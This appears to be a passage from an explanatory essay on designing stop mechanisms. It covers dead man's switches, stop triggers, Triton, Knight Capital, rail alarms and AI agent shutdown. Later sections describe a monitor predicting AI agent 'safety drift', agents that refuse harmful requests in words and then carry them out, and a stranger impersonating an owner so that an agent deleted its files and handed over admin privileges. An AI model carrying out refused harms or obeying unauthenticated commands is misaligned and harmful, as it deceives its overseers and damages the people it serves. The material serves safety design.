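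A dead man's switch applies the principle to the operator. A train driver has to keep a handle or pedal pressed, and the brakes come on if the driver collapses and lets go. But a slumped body can keep a pedal down, and a driver tired of holding it can wedge it with a bag. Many trains therefore also have a vigilance device, which requires the driver to act at intervals, for example by pressing a button when a light comes on. A startled person may clench the hand instead of opening it, so the enabling switch on a robot's portable control panel lets the robot move only while the technician holds the switch in a middle position.

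A watchdog timer does the same job for a computer. The timer is a separate circuit that counts down, say from 100 milliseconds, and the control program has to reset it before it reaches zero. If the program crashes or gets stuck, the resets stop and the timer shuts down the machine. If a minor routine sends the resets by itself, it may keep sending them after the part of the program that reads the sensors has frozen. Programmers therefore usually have the program reset the timer only after the important tasks have finished. Some watchdogs also stop the machine if a reset comes too early, since a program stuck in a fast loop might send resets continuously. An expiring permission for a software agent works on the same principle.

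Rules for people can have a safe default as well. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, a driver who ran over a detonator, an explosive charge that guards clipped to the rail, had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If no further signal followed, its absence "must be considered equal to the exhibition of a Danger Signal" (quoted in Perez), because the guard who should have been waving a flag might be injured or out of sight. But the rule applied only after an explosion, so if the guard never placed a detonator, the driver had no reason to stop. The track circuit later closed this gap, since a stalled train sets the signal behind it to danger without anyone having to walk back.

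### An attack on a plant's safety controllers

Failure rates measure accidental faults, which are unlikely to disable several independent channels at the same time. An attacker can disable them all at once and can choose a time when an emergency shutdown is needed. In 2017, hackers installed malware, later named Triton, on the safety controllers responsible for emergency shutdown at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East.

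The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, a 2022 press release, summarises an indictment of a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute. The indictment alleges that he and others designed the Triton malware to make the safety system operate unsafely while it appeared to work normally. No court has tested these allegations, although the US government has publicly attributed the malware to the institute. If the allegations are true, the operators would have seen a stop function that appeared to work but might have done nothing in an emergency.

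The attack failed mainly because bugs in the malware triggered the plant's fail-safe default. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), several controllers detected an anomaly, and the plant automatically went to a safe state. The investigation of that shutdown uncovered the intruders. Better-written malware might have stayed hidden until the plant needed to shut down.

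The hackers reached the safety controllers through the plant's office and control networks. The FBI advises operators to keep safety systems on isolated networks and to let data out only through one-way gateways. It also recommends locking the controllers in cabinets and showing an alarm on operators' screens whenever a controller's key switch is set to allow reprogramming. The FBI warned that a similar attack could work against other manufacturers' safety systems.

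A calculation of the probability of failure on demand (PFD) does not cover deliberate attacks. ISO 13849-1 leaves IT security to other documents, so a stop function can meet performance level e and still be open to attack. Process plants have further layers of protection behind the automatic shutdown, including relief valves. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure overcomes the spring, and it has no software for an attacker to change.

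## Choosing the conditions that trigger a stop

Even a reliable stop function does nothing until its trigger occurs. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, said of a new kill switch for AI agents that "a brake doesn’t tell you when to press it". Designers have to choose the trigger before they know exactly what will go wrong. If it is too sensitive, the system will keep stopping for no reason, but if it is not sensitive enough, the system won't stop in time to prevent harm.

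The simplest trigger is a measured limit, such as a tank level of 95 percent. It is easy to test, but it does not account for how fast the measurement is changing. A reactor that is heating by 20 degrees a minute may be impossible to cool in time once it reaches its temperature limit, so the designer can add a trigger on the rate, such as 5 degrees a minute. Rate triggers are more prone to spurious stops because a brief flicker in the sensor looks like a very fast change. Designers usually ignore a reading until it has lasted for a moment, but this delays the stop, so a light curtain would have to stand farther from the robot.

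Loss of signal can also trigger a stop, as with the watchdog timer. The designer must then decide how long a silence to tolerate. A remotely driven cart moving at 5 metres per second covers 2.5 metres during a half-second timeout. A shorter timeout would reduce that distance, but a few lost radio messages might then stop the cart several times a day.

A system can also stop when it leaves the conditions in which its designers showed it to be safe. An automated car approved only for dry motorways should stop driving itself when it starts to snow, usually after asking the driver to take over. This trigger covers dangers that nobody thought to list, but it fails if the car can't detect the snow, for example because snow is covering its cameras.

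Some problems can be seen only as a pattern over many steps. For example, forty payments of $900 to new accounts within an hour are probably not routine, even though any one of them may be.

Finally, the trigger can be a human judgement, as it is for every emergency stop, but people do not always act on a written rule. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, such as when the aircraft is too fast or too high. According to a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites, they do so in only about 3 percent of unstable approaches. Most of the other landings presumably end well, so pilots come to believe that continuing is safe. The industry has responded with automated warnings that are hard to ignore.

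### Warnings, slowdowns and pauses

A full stop is often the last of several responses. A robot cell might have a laser scanner that divides the floor into zones. A lamp flashes when someone enters the outer zone, the arm slows when the person comes closer, and it stops when the person reaches the inner zone. Because a slow arm needs less time to stop, the inner zone can be smaller than it would be for an arm at full speed.

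A warning is useful only if someone has time to act on it. Suppose a tank has an alarm at 85 percent and an automatic shutdown at 95 percent, and the level rises by one percentage point a minute. The operator has ten minutes to find and close the right valve. If that takes fifteen, the shutdown will happen anyway.

A pause keeps the work ready to resume. An AI agent can wait for a person's approval before it sends an email, and a short wait usually does little harm. A chemical plant may have to either run at a lower rate or shut down completely, because the reaction cannot be paused.

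### When a stop is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that harm will follow if the system keeps running. *H* is the harm that stopping now would avoid, and *C* is the cost of the stop, including lost production and any danger that the stop itself creates. On average, continuing costs *p* × *H* more in avoidable harm, while stopping costs *C*. It is therefore better to stop when

p × H > C, or equivalently p > C / H

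*H* excludes harm that would happen anyway. Suppose a leak would cause $1,000,000 of damage, and $200,000 of that would occur even if the plant stopped now. *H* is then $800,000. If the stop costs $8,000, the threshold is 8,000 / 800,000, or 1 percent.

If operators stop whenever the probability is exactly 1 percent, 99 of every 100 stops will turn out to be unnecessary. The threshold is still correct, because 100 stops cost $800,000, the same amount the one necessary stop saves. A manager who criticises operators for each unnecessary stop will push them to wait too long.

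Waiting also raises the threshold. If most of the damage has already happened and a stop would avoid only $80,000, the threshold becomes 10 percent. Stopping is therefore most valuable early, when the evidence is usually weakest.

A milder response has its own threshold. Suppose that slowing the process would cost $800 and avoid half the harm, or $400,000. Slowing is then worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 0.2 percent. Stopping instead of slowing would avoid another $400,000 but cost another $7,200, so it is worthwhile only above 1.8 percent. An operator who can slow the process should therefore intervene sooner but stop it completely less often.

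The harm a stop causes can depend on where the system is. Perez writes that the passenger alarm on current trains applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations the train keeps going and the driver decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely. False alarms also cause delays. One British train company counted 219 malicious uses in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, about 19 minutes each.

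The formula is harder to use when the harm is someone's death, since people disagree about how to compare a death with lost production. It is also unreliable when the threshold is extremely low. If the avoidable harm were $8 billion, the threshold would be one in a million, and nobody can estimate the probability of an unfamiliar failure that precisely. A fixed limit with a wide margin is more dependable in such cases.

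### Combining several sensors

Sensors are sometimes wrong, so designers often install several and set a rule for how many must agree. Suppose each sensor has a 1 percent chance of missing a hazard and a 1 percent chance of giving a false alarm when there is none, and the errors are independent. A one-of-two scheme stops the system if either sensor detects a hazard. It misses a hazard only if both sensors miss it, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 percent. But it stops falsely if either sensor gives a false alarm, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99², or about 2 percent.

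A two-of-three scheme goes wrong only if at least two sensors are wrong at once. The probability is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 percent, both for missing a hazard that is present and for stopping when there is none. The last column of the table assumes that a hazard is present in one of every 10,000 checks.

| Scheme | Hazards missed | False stops | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
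| One sensor | 1% | 1% | About 1% |
| One of two | 0.01% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Two of two | 2% | 0.01% | 50% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 25% |

With the costs from the leak example, one-of-two is a poor choice. In 10,000 checks it would cause about 200 false stops, costing $1.6 million, to avoid a loss of $800,000. Two-of-three would cause about three false stops, costing $24,000. Two-of-two needs one fewer sensor and would cost about the same on average, counting both its false stops and the hazards it misses. But it misses one hazard in fifty, which is hard to accept if the hazard can injure someone.

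A one-of-two rule, in which either of two signals triggers a stop, makes sense where a missed hazard is far worse than a false stop, or where alarms are rarely false. For example, the safety relay on an emergency stop button stops the machine if either of its two circuits opens. People rarely press the button for no reason, and the circuits are simple enough that false signals are uncommon.

These figures are too optimistic if the sensors share weaknesses. If a tenth of each sensor's errors affect all three sensors together, two-of-three will be wrong at least 0.1 percent of the time, more than three times the calculated figure. Maintenance also matters because when one of the three sensors fails silently, the scheme becomes two-of-two, and both remaining sensors must detect the hazard to trigger a stop.

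### Knight Capital's missing trigger

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American brokerage, had several signs that its trading system was malfunctioning, but none of them triggered a stop. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, describes the events in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

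Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July, the company installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new code reused a software flag that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it, and in 2005 the company had moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete. When orders with the flag reached the eighth server, Power Peg kept sending orders to the market without checking whether it had already bought or sold enough.

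In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. Knight was left with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and had sold short about $3.15 billion of 74 others. It lost more than $460 million, roughly $10 million for each minute the router ran.

The first warnings came an hour and a half before the market opened. An internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the limit was not connected to the router, and the monitoring screen did not display the limit or give an automatic alert.

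At the average rate that morning, the unwanted trades would have passed $2 million in about a second. Even a $100 million limit, high enough to avoid most spurious stops, would have halted the router within a minute if Knight had connected the limit to it. The SEC also pointed to a simpler safeguard, comparing the orders that left the router with those that had entered it. Knight knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because one of its trading groups already had them for some strategies.

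Knight also had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system, so they tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which allowed further orders to activate Power Peg on those servers too. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under its rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

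### Circuit breakers on stock markets

Stock markets have triggers for halting all trading, known as market-wide circuit breakers. In the United States, trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies' share prices, falls 7 percent below the previous day's close. It pauses again at 13 percent and ends for the day at 20 percent. Neither pause applies in the last 35 minutes of a normal trading day. In March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, the 7 percent trigger halted trading on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. The index did not fall 13 percent on any of those days, although it closed about 12 percent down on the 16th.

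China introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016, with a 15-minute pause at 5 percent and a halt for the rest of the day at 7 percent. The market hit both limits on 4 January, the first day of trading under the new rules. On 7 January it hit both again within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the mechanism from the next day.

The breaker appeared to have sped up the selling. As prices approached a limit, investors had a reason to sell quickly before a halt stopped them from trading. Economists call this the magnet effect. After the pause at 5 percent, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market for the day. In the American system, prices must fall a further six points after the first pause, and that triggers another pause instead of a closure. But two days of trading are not enough to show how much of the selling the breaker caused, because investors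 were also worried about China's currency and the expected end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders.

Designers of stop triggers for people, or for software that can plan, have to consider how behaviour will change near the limit. Traders, for example, can react to a published threshold before the market reaches it, whereas being near a level sensor does not make the liquid in a tank rise faster.

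### Misread alarms at La Porte

At DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, the alarms worked but staff misread them. On 15 November 2014, about 24,000 pounds (11 tonnes) of methyl mercaptan, a toxic and flammable chemical, escaped and killed four workers. The US Chemical Safety Board reconstructed the accident in *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019).

Workers had been trying for days to clear a blocked pipe. Their efforts released some methyl mercaptan and set off 32 gas alarms in the 17 hours before the accident. Some staff came to see the alarms as part of the repair work. At 2:51 a.m., different alarms indicated high pressure. The blockage had cleared, and liquid methyl mercaptan was flowing into the vent pipes, but staff blamed a familiar build-up of condensate, which they believed was mostly water and usually drained by hand. A worker, probably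 the shift supervisor, opened the drain valves, and the escaping chemical killed him.

Three gas detectors in the building triggered alarms between 3:24 and 3:26. The control room operator was still working on the pressure problem and did not realise that a major leak was under way. A few minutes later, a worker inside the building radioed for help. Two of the four people who died had gone in to help their colleagues.

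DuPont had set the gas alarms to go off at 25 parts per million, two and a half times the legal ceiling for workers' exposure. It had also set the detectors in the building to read no higher than that, so no one could tell from the reading whether a leak was moderate or had reached 150 parts per million, which is immediately dangerous to life. The alarms appeared only in the control room, so people in the building depended on someone there to interpret them and pass on the warning.

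A lower alarm setting alone would probably have produced even more alarms during the repair, and staff might have paid even less attention to each one. Two alarms might have worked better, one for small leaks and another, at a higher concentration, that automatically started sirens and lights inside the building. The pressure alarm also had two possible causes, and the usual remedy for one was deadly if the other was to blame, so staff needed a way to check what was in the pipe before they opened it.

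### Slow drift in AI agents

An AI agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. For example, it might read customer records, summarize them and email the summary, with private details still in it, to someone outside the company. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) call this safety drift, and *SafetyDrift* describes a monitor designed to stop the agent before the harmful step.

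The monitor tracks three things: the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules turn these into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. The first two measures never go down during a run, because later actions can't undo an exposure such as reading a password. The monitor assigns the violated level when an agent that has accessed sensitive data then does something irreversible over a network.

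Dhodapkar and Pishori used recorded runs to estimate how often agents move from one level to another. Their model is a Markov chain, which assumes that the next level depends only on the current one. Across all tasks, an agent at the mild level had a 13 percent chance of committing a violation on the next step, a 74 percent chance of staying at mild and a 13 percent chance of moving to elevated. At the elevated level, the chance of a violation on the next step was 7 percent. The chance that an agent at mild would commit a violation within two steps was therefore 0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07, or about 24 percent. Within five steps, it was 46 percent. The monitor looks up such a probability for the type of task and intervenes if it exceeds a threshold.

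The experiment used 357 runs of 40 tasks in a simulated environment, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet as the agent. The researchers built the model from 285 runs and tested it on the other 72. The monitor caught 36 of the 38 runs that ended in a violation, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and wrongly flagged 4 of the 34 safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 20 of the violating runs and wrongly flagged 13 of the safe ones.

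Much of this success may come from knowing the type of task. All 100 runs of research and communication tasks ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the 157 technical runs did. Flagging every research and communication task and every data-handling task before it started would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97 percent) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (12 percent). Those rates are about as good as the monitor's. The monitor's advantage is that it lets the agent do some of the work before intervening.

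The definition of a violation is also crude. The system records that the agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but it does not check what the email contained. An agent that removed every private detail could still count as a violator, and Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may have inflated the violation rate for communication tasks. They also claim that every unsupervised agent will eventually commit a violation, but this follows from their model having no state for a finished task, so a run can only continue or end in a violation. They note that real agents finish their work and stop.

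Dhodapkar and Pishori found a good balance between missed violations and false alarms at thresholds of about 40 to 50 percent. By the formula above, a threshold of 40 percent is right only if the avoidable harm is 2.5 times the harm caused by the stop. A leak of customer records is likely to be far worse than a few minutes' interruption, so the threshold should usually be much lower. The monitor would then interrupt most communication tasks, which may be tolerable if it only pauses the agent until a person approves the next step, one of the responses they suggest.

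Another possible trigger is the agent's own refusal. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) uses "safety drift" for a different problem: agents refuse a harmful request in words but later begin to carry it out, because the software running them does not treat the refusal as final. Ending the run automatically after a refusal would not require anyone to estimate a probability, but a mistaken refusal would also end legitimate work.

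## Who may stop a system

Steven McCluskey, who died after the escalator accident at Davis station in February 2026, fell at the bottom of the escalator shortly before five in the morning. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Perez writes that riders passed him on the adjacent staircase, that two pulled at him briefly and moved on, and that the first call for help came after about twenty minutes. Any of those riders could have pressed the marked stop button beside the escalator without asking anyone.

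The choice of who may stop a system can leave it running when somebody should stop it, or let somebody stop it without cause. Reducing one risk often increases the other. Washington's transit authority, for example, at first avoided drawing attention to the stop buttons on its escalators because officials feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs in 1989, after clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider.

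The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs Davis station, responded to McCluskey's death with a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. Elevator World's *MBTA Escalator's Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026) reported that the same escalator caught a woman's clothing on 31 July. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reported that the rider ahead of her pressed the button. The woman injured her hand. According to Perez, the escalator stopped after about two minutes.

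The campaign may have helped, but one rescue isn't enough to tell. People had also learned about the button from news of the death, and the July helper was on the same escalator, while the February riders were on the stairs. In June, passers-by also pressed the button when an escalator in neighbouring Cambridge caught someone's loose clothing, and that person was unhurt, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026).

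Not all the February riders were indifferent either, since two tried to pull McCluskey free. Perez cites research on security camera footage that found at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts. Conflicts differ from accidents, but the finding suggests that some people at Davis would have helped if they had thought of the button.

### Open access, with penalties for misuse

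Where anyone may press the stop button, as on an escalator, transport authorities try to deter pranks with penalties. London's railway byelaws allow fines for stopping an escalator except in an emergency, or for activating any emergency system "without reasonable cause". The phrase "without reasonable cause" should protect someone who acts in good faith but turns out to be wrong. A fine for every unnecessary stop would give bystanders one more reason to hesitate.

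If nobody knows who pressed an escalator's stop button, penalties are hard to enforce and an injured rider may have nobody to sue. In *Holzhauer v. Saks & Co.*, a 1997 case that Perez cites, a Maryland court declined to presume that the escalator's operator was at fault.

The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules also spread authority widely, but only among staff. Engine drivers, guards, gatekeepers and fog-signalmen could all stop a train by placing detonators on the line, and all had to carry detonators on duty. Without the requirement to carry them, a gatekeeper who saw an obstruction would have had the authority to stop a train but no means of doing it.

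### Recommending and ordering a shutdown

Letting anyone press a stop button works poorly in a refinery, because most people cannot judge from a reading or a smell whether a shutdown is necessary. US federal rules reserve emergency shutdown for qualified operators, so other workers who notice a hazard have only the right to refuse work that they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury. The Supreme Court recognised this right in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). Refusing gets the worker out of danger, but the unit keeps running.

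California divided the authority differently after a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond. Under a rule that took effect in October 2017, refinery employers must guarantee every employee the authority to recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a process safety hazard. The qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. An operator who has not seen a leak can therefore shut down the unit on the recommendation of a maintenance worker who does not know which valve to close first.

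This arrangement depends on the operator taking the recommendation seriously, which may be difficult if a shutdown would be expensive and the worker might be wrong. It also takes time. A conversation may be quick enough for a slow leak, but a reactor heating out of control needs an automatic shutdown.

Government agencies can have limited authority to stop dangerous operations. A US workplace safety inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant. The inspector can only inform the employer and the workers and recommend that the Secretary of Labor ask a federal court for an order. The court's involvement helps prevent an unjustified closure, but the plant may keep running in the meantime. The Environmental Protection Agency, by contrast, can issue its own order for up to sixty days when a lawsuit is impracticable.

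Aviation regulators can act alone and on early evidence. In March 2019, after two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the aircraft before investigators had established the cause. It acted two days after China and one day after the European regulator, which shows that an agency with full authority can still be slow to use it.

Agencies can also stop too much. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blowout in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A judge blocked the order that year, faulting the government for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government then issued a second, similar order. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and that two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

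### The passenger alarm at Holland Park

Any London Underground passenger can raise the alarm by pulling a handle, but most of the response is left to the driver. The handle applies the brakes only if at least part of the train is at a platform. *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014), the official report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, shows in detail how this arrangement can fail.

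On 25 August 2013, staff at Notting Hill Gate reported a burning smell from a train that was leaving for Holland Park. The line controllers then had 73 seconds to tell the driver by radio to wait at Holland Park, but nobody did. RAIB could not establish why, but the controllers were changing shifts at the time.

The train set off again and had travelled about five metres when a passenger pulled the first alarm and the brakes came on. Passengers therefore had the power to stop the train, but not to open its doors. Because the front of the train was now in the tunnel, where a passenger could step out beside a live rail, the driver had to find out what was wrong before opening the doors. If the whole train had still been at the platform, the rules would have required him to open them before investigating.

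The driver asked the passengers over the intercom what the problem was. They shouted that there was a fire, but he heard "fight". They pulled seven alarms over almost three minutes. The driver believed there was only one, because he thought the later alarms were the first one sounding again, and his training had covered alarms from only one carriage at a time. He then went to investigate without his handheld radio, which the rules did not require him to take. Two controllers, watching on camera as passengers climbed out of his train, tried repeatedly to call him.

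The first passenger climbed out about 100 seconds after the train stopped. The driver opened the doors after just under four minutes, by which time about 13 people had got out by themselves. According to RAIB, they reached the platform, most of them over barriers between the carriages, though Perez writes that they climbed onto the track. Those climbing over the barriers could have fallen onto the track. Nobody reported an injury, and the train was not on fire.

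Only the driver could open all the doors at once, but he knew less about the smoke than his passengers did. A member of station staff had to open the first set of doors from outside. When an alarm mainly informs someone else, the message has to be clear and the people who sent it need a prompt reply. A short announcement to the whole train might have been enough, because several passengers said they had been waiting for one.

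RAIB made six recommendations, including a better alarm panel for drivers and training for incidents with several alarms. In a letter for the rail regulator, Eyles (2015) listed all six as implemented. According to RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status*, however, London Underground had only reviewed the alarm panel's design and proposed no further action.

The 2023 incident at Clapham Common was similar, again with smoke and locked doors. Passengers and people on the platform broke some of the windows, and Railway Gazette reports that staff began opening the doors only after about four and a half minutes. A new panel on the Central Line's trains would not have helped, because this train belonged to a different line, but better training might have. RAIB (2024) found that staff still lacked the procedures and training to manage incidents where passengers' behaviour can escalate quickly. It named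 London Underground's failure to fully apply and retain the lessons of Holland Park as a possible underlying factor.

### Authority that goes unused

Riders at Davis may not have known about the button, but airline pilots know how to break off an unstable approach and go around (climb away and try again). They have both the authority and a duty to do so, yet they rarely do. Going around guarantees a delay, while continuing is unlikely to cause an accident, so each crew has a reason to make an exception for itself.

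If people with training, authority and a duty to stop usually carry on, adding another person with a stop button may achieve little. Perez argues that the safest design is sometimes a machine that stops itself and then calls a person. This takes the decision away from someone under pressure to continue, but it is dangerous if the machine misjudges the situation. On the 737 MAX, flight-control software that acted without the pilots' command contributed to both crashes.

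### Checking who gives the command

An escalator's stop button doesn't check who is pressing it and hardly needs to, since only someone beside the escalator can reach it. A command to an AI agent, however, can come from anywhere. In a case that Shapira and colleagues documented in 2026 and Perez retells, a stranger changed his display name to match an agent owner's and gave the agent instructions. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges. It had identified its owner mainly by the display name and the tone of the conversation.

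The usual remedy is authentication. For example, the owner's device can hold a secret key and use it to compute a code from the command and the time of sending. A program outside the agent, which has the same key, recomputes the code and carries out the command only if the two codes match. Copying the owner's name is therefore not enough to issue a command. Resending a recorded command also fails, because the program rejects commands with an outdated time. Perez likewise argues that the agent should not be able to decide whether a valid stop command applies to it.

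Authentication can also lock out the only person able to help. Perez imagines an agent that lets an internet-connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account. He proposes that the law require a clearly marked manual control on any physical equipment an agent operates, so anyone present could stop the equipment without a password.

The stranger's instructions had three effects that call for different levels of protection. A pause usually causes little disruption and is easy to undo, so many people could have permission to order one. Deleting files or transferring privileges can do lasting damage, so the agent's operator should check the identity of anyone who asks for either, or who asks to restart an agent that somebody else has stopped. Pauses need stricter control when an agent does urgent work, such as dispatching ambulances, because an attacker could cause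 harm by repeatedly pausing it.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez also tried to measure how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm. He used the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents under the same written rules, recording whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez fixed the procedure for settling disagreements after previewing 200 incidents but before applying it to the whole set, and he decided the hard cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, which left 1,213.

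Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these incidents, or 80 percent. In the other 241, the stop came from:

- a private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product (76)
- a government agency (58)
- a court (41)
- a platform or infrastructure provider (34)
- an automatic cutoff in the system itself (32)

The 80 percent includes harms that ended almost as soon as they began. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry, and the Tesla's driver died. Perez counts this as an incident without a stop, but a person had hardly any time to intervene.

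In 340 of the 972 incidents, a stop was available and nobody used it, much as at Davis. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something was missing, which Perez classifies as legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and technology in 126. His example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that scored defendants' risk of reoffending. US courts used its scores in bail and sentencing decisions for years despite evidence of errors and racial bias, because no institution was set up to suspend or withdraw it.

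| Group | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Non-agentic systems | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems assisting a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The pattern reverses for physical harm and for agentic systems, which Perez defines broadly to include driverless cars and patrol robots. Of the 30 agentic cases that lacked technology, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and 6 involved software agents. Six cases are too few for companies to learn much about the software agents they now deploy.

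The two models' agreement was modest. They agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 percent of incidents and on whether a stop was feasible in 60 percent. Researchers often correct for chance agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Zero means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility, which implies chance agreement of about 63 percent and 41 percent respectively. Perez notes that kappa can understate agreement when most cases fall into one category. This caveat is a better defence of the finding that most systems were not stopped than of the feasibility judgements, where chance agreement was much lower.

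The split between missing authority and missing technology is even less reliable, because it has no agreement score. It also depends on a coding rule that counted deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps, even though reliable screening of such content was listed in the same rules as not technically feasible. Technology would become the more common missing element if 191 of the 506 authority cases were recoded as missing technology, and informational harms alone account for 236 of those 506.

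The incidents are not a representative sample either, because the database relies on public reports of things that went wrong. When an engineer shuts down a faulty system before it hurts anyone, the public rarely hears about it. People could therefore be stopping a much larger share of all dangerous malfunctions than the 20 percent in Perez's data.

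## Reaching a safe state, holding it and restarting

A system that has stopped can still hurt people if nothing keeps it in a safe state. When an earthquake struck Japan in March 2011, the three operating reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant shut down automatically, as designed. But nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction ends, at first about 6 or 7 percent of full power, so it still has to be cooled. The tsunami that followed cut the power to the cooling systems, and all three cores melted.

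Designers therefore have to decide what state a system should end in, what keeps it there, how long it stays there, and who may release it and on what evidence. These questions are fairly easy to answer for a welding robot, because springs keep its brakes closed without power. They are harder for a tank of reacting chemicals, a car in traffic or a train on a slope.

### An ordered shutdown in a chemical plant

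Suppose a reactor combines two liquids that give off heat as they react. The first is already in the vessel, and a pump gradually adds the second. A stirrer mixes them while cold water circulates around the vessel. Cutting all the power would stop the pump, which helps, but it would also stop the stirrer and the cooling. The liquid that had not yet reacted would keep reacting and heating the vessel. If the mixture became hot enough to decompose, it would produce gas and more heat until the pressure opened the relief valve or burst the vessel.

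An ordered shutdown closes the feed valve first. The cooling and the stirrer keep running, on backup power if necessary, until the remaining liquid has reacted. The system lowers the pressure and turns off the machinery only after that. If the temperature rises anyway, some plants can inject a chemical that stops the reaction or drop the contents into a tank of cold liquid.

The amount of unreacted liquid in the reactor determines whether it needs cooling after a stop. Suppose the reactor holds 5,000 kg of mixture, and warming each kilogram by one degree takes 2 kJ. Warming the whole mixture by one degree then takes 10,000 kJ. If each kilogram of unreacted liquid releases 1,500 kJ when it reacts, 300 kg can heat the mixture by 300 × 1,500 / 10,000, or 45 degrees. Starting from 80°C, the mixture would reach 125°C without cooling. If it decomposes at 120°C, every shutdown with that much unreacted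 liquid depends on the cooling system.

Operators could instead add the second liquid more slowly, so that there is never more than 200 kg of it unreacted. The temperature would then rise by 30 degrees, to a peak of 110°C. Applying inherently safe design to the stop in this way would leave the reactor in a safe state even after a complete power failure, but it would slow production.

The calculation fails if liquid builds up unnoticed. When a stirrer breaks down, the second liquid may settle in a separate layer that hardly reacts, so the temperature stays low and the vessel looks safe. If an operator then restarts the stirrer, the layers mix and the whole reaction starts at once. Before restarting anything, staff need to know what has collected in the vessel since the stop.

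Plants put several layers of protection between a fault and a disaster, each acting later than the one before. In this reactor, an alarm at 90°C might prompt the operator to reduce the feed, and an automatic shutdown might follow at 100°C. If the pressure still climbs, the relief valve opens and sends the vapour to a flare, which burns it, or a scrubber, which washes out the harmful chemicals. The valve protects the vessel but does not stop the reaction, and the flare or scrubber has to be working too.

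Engineers estimate how often an accident will happen by multiplying the frequency of the initial failure by the probability that each layer of protection fails. Suppose the cooling fails once in ten years, the operator misses one alarm in 10, and the automatic shutdown and the relief valve each fail once in 100 demands. The vessel would then burst 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 times a year, or once in a million years. But if the alarm and the shutdown read the same temperature sensor, and that sensor is faulty on one demand in 200, both layers fail at least that often. A burst becomes at least five times as likely.

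### The minimal risk condition and the Cruise accident

When an automated car cannot continue its trip and no driver is there to take over, it should bring itself to a minimal risk condition. In J3016, the recommended practice on driving automation from the engineering association SAE International, this term means a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The car might stop in its lane or pull over to the kerb. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the risk in this condition need not be minimal, and that J3016 explicitly excludes safety from its scope.

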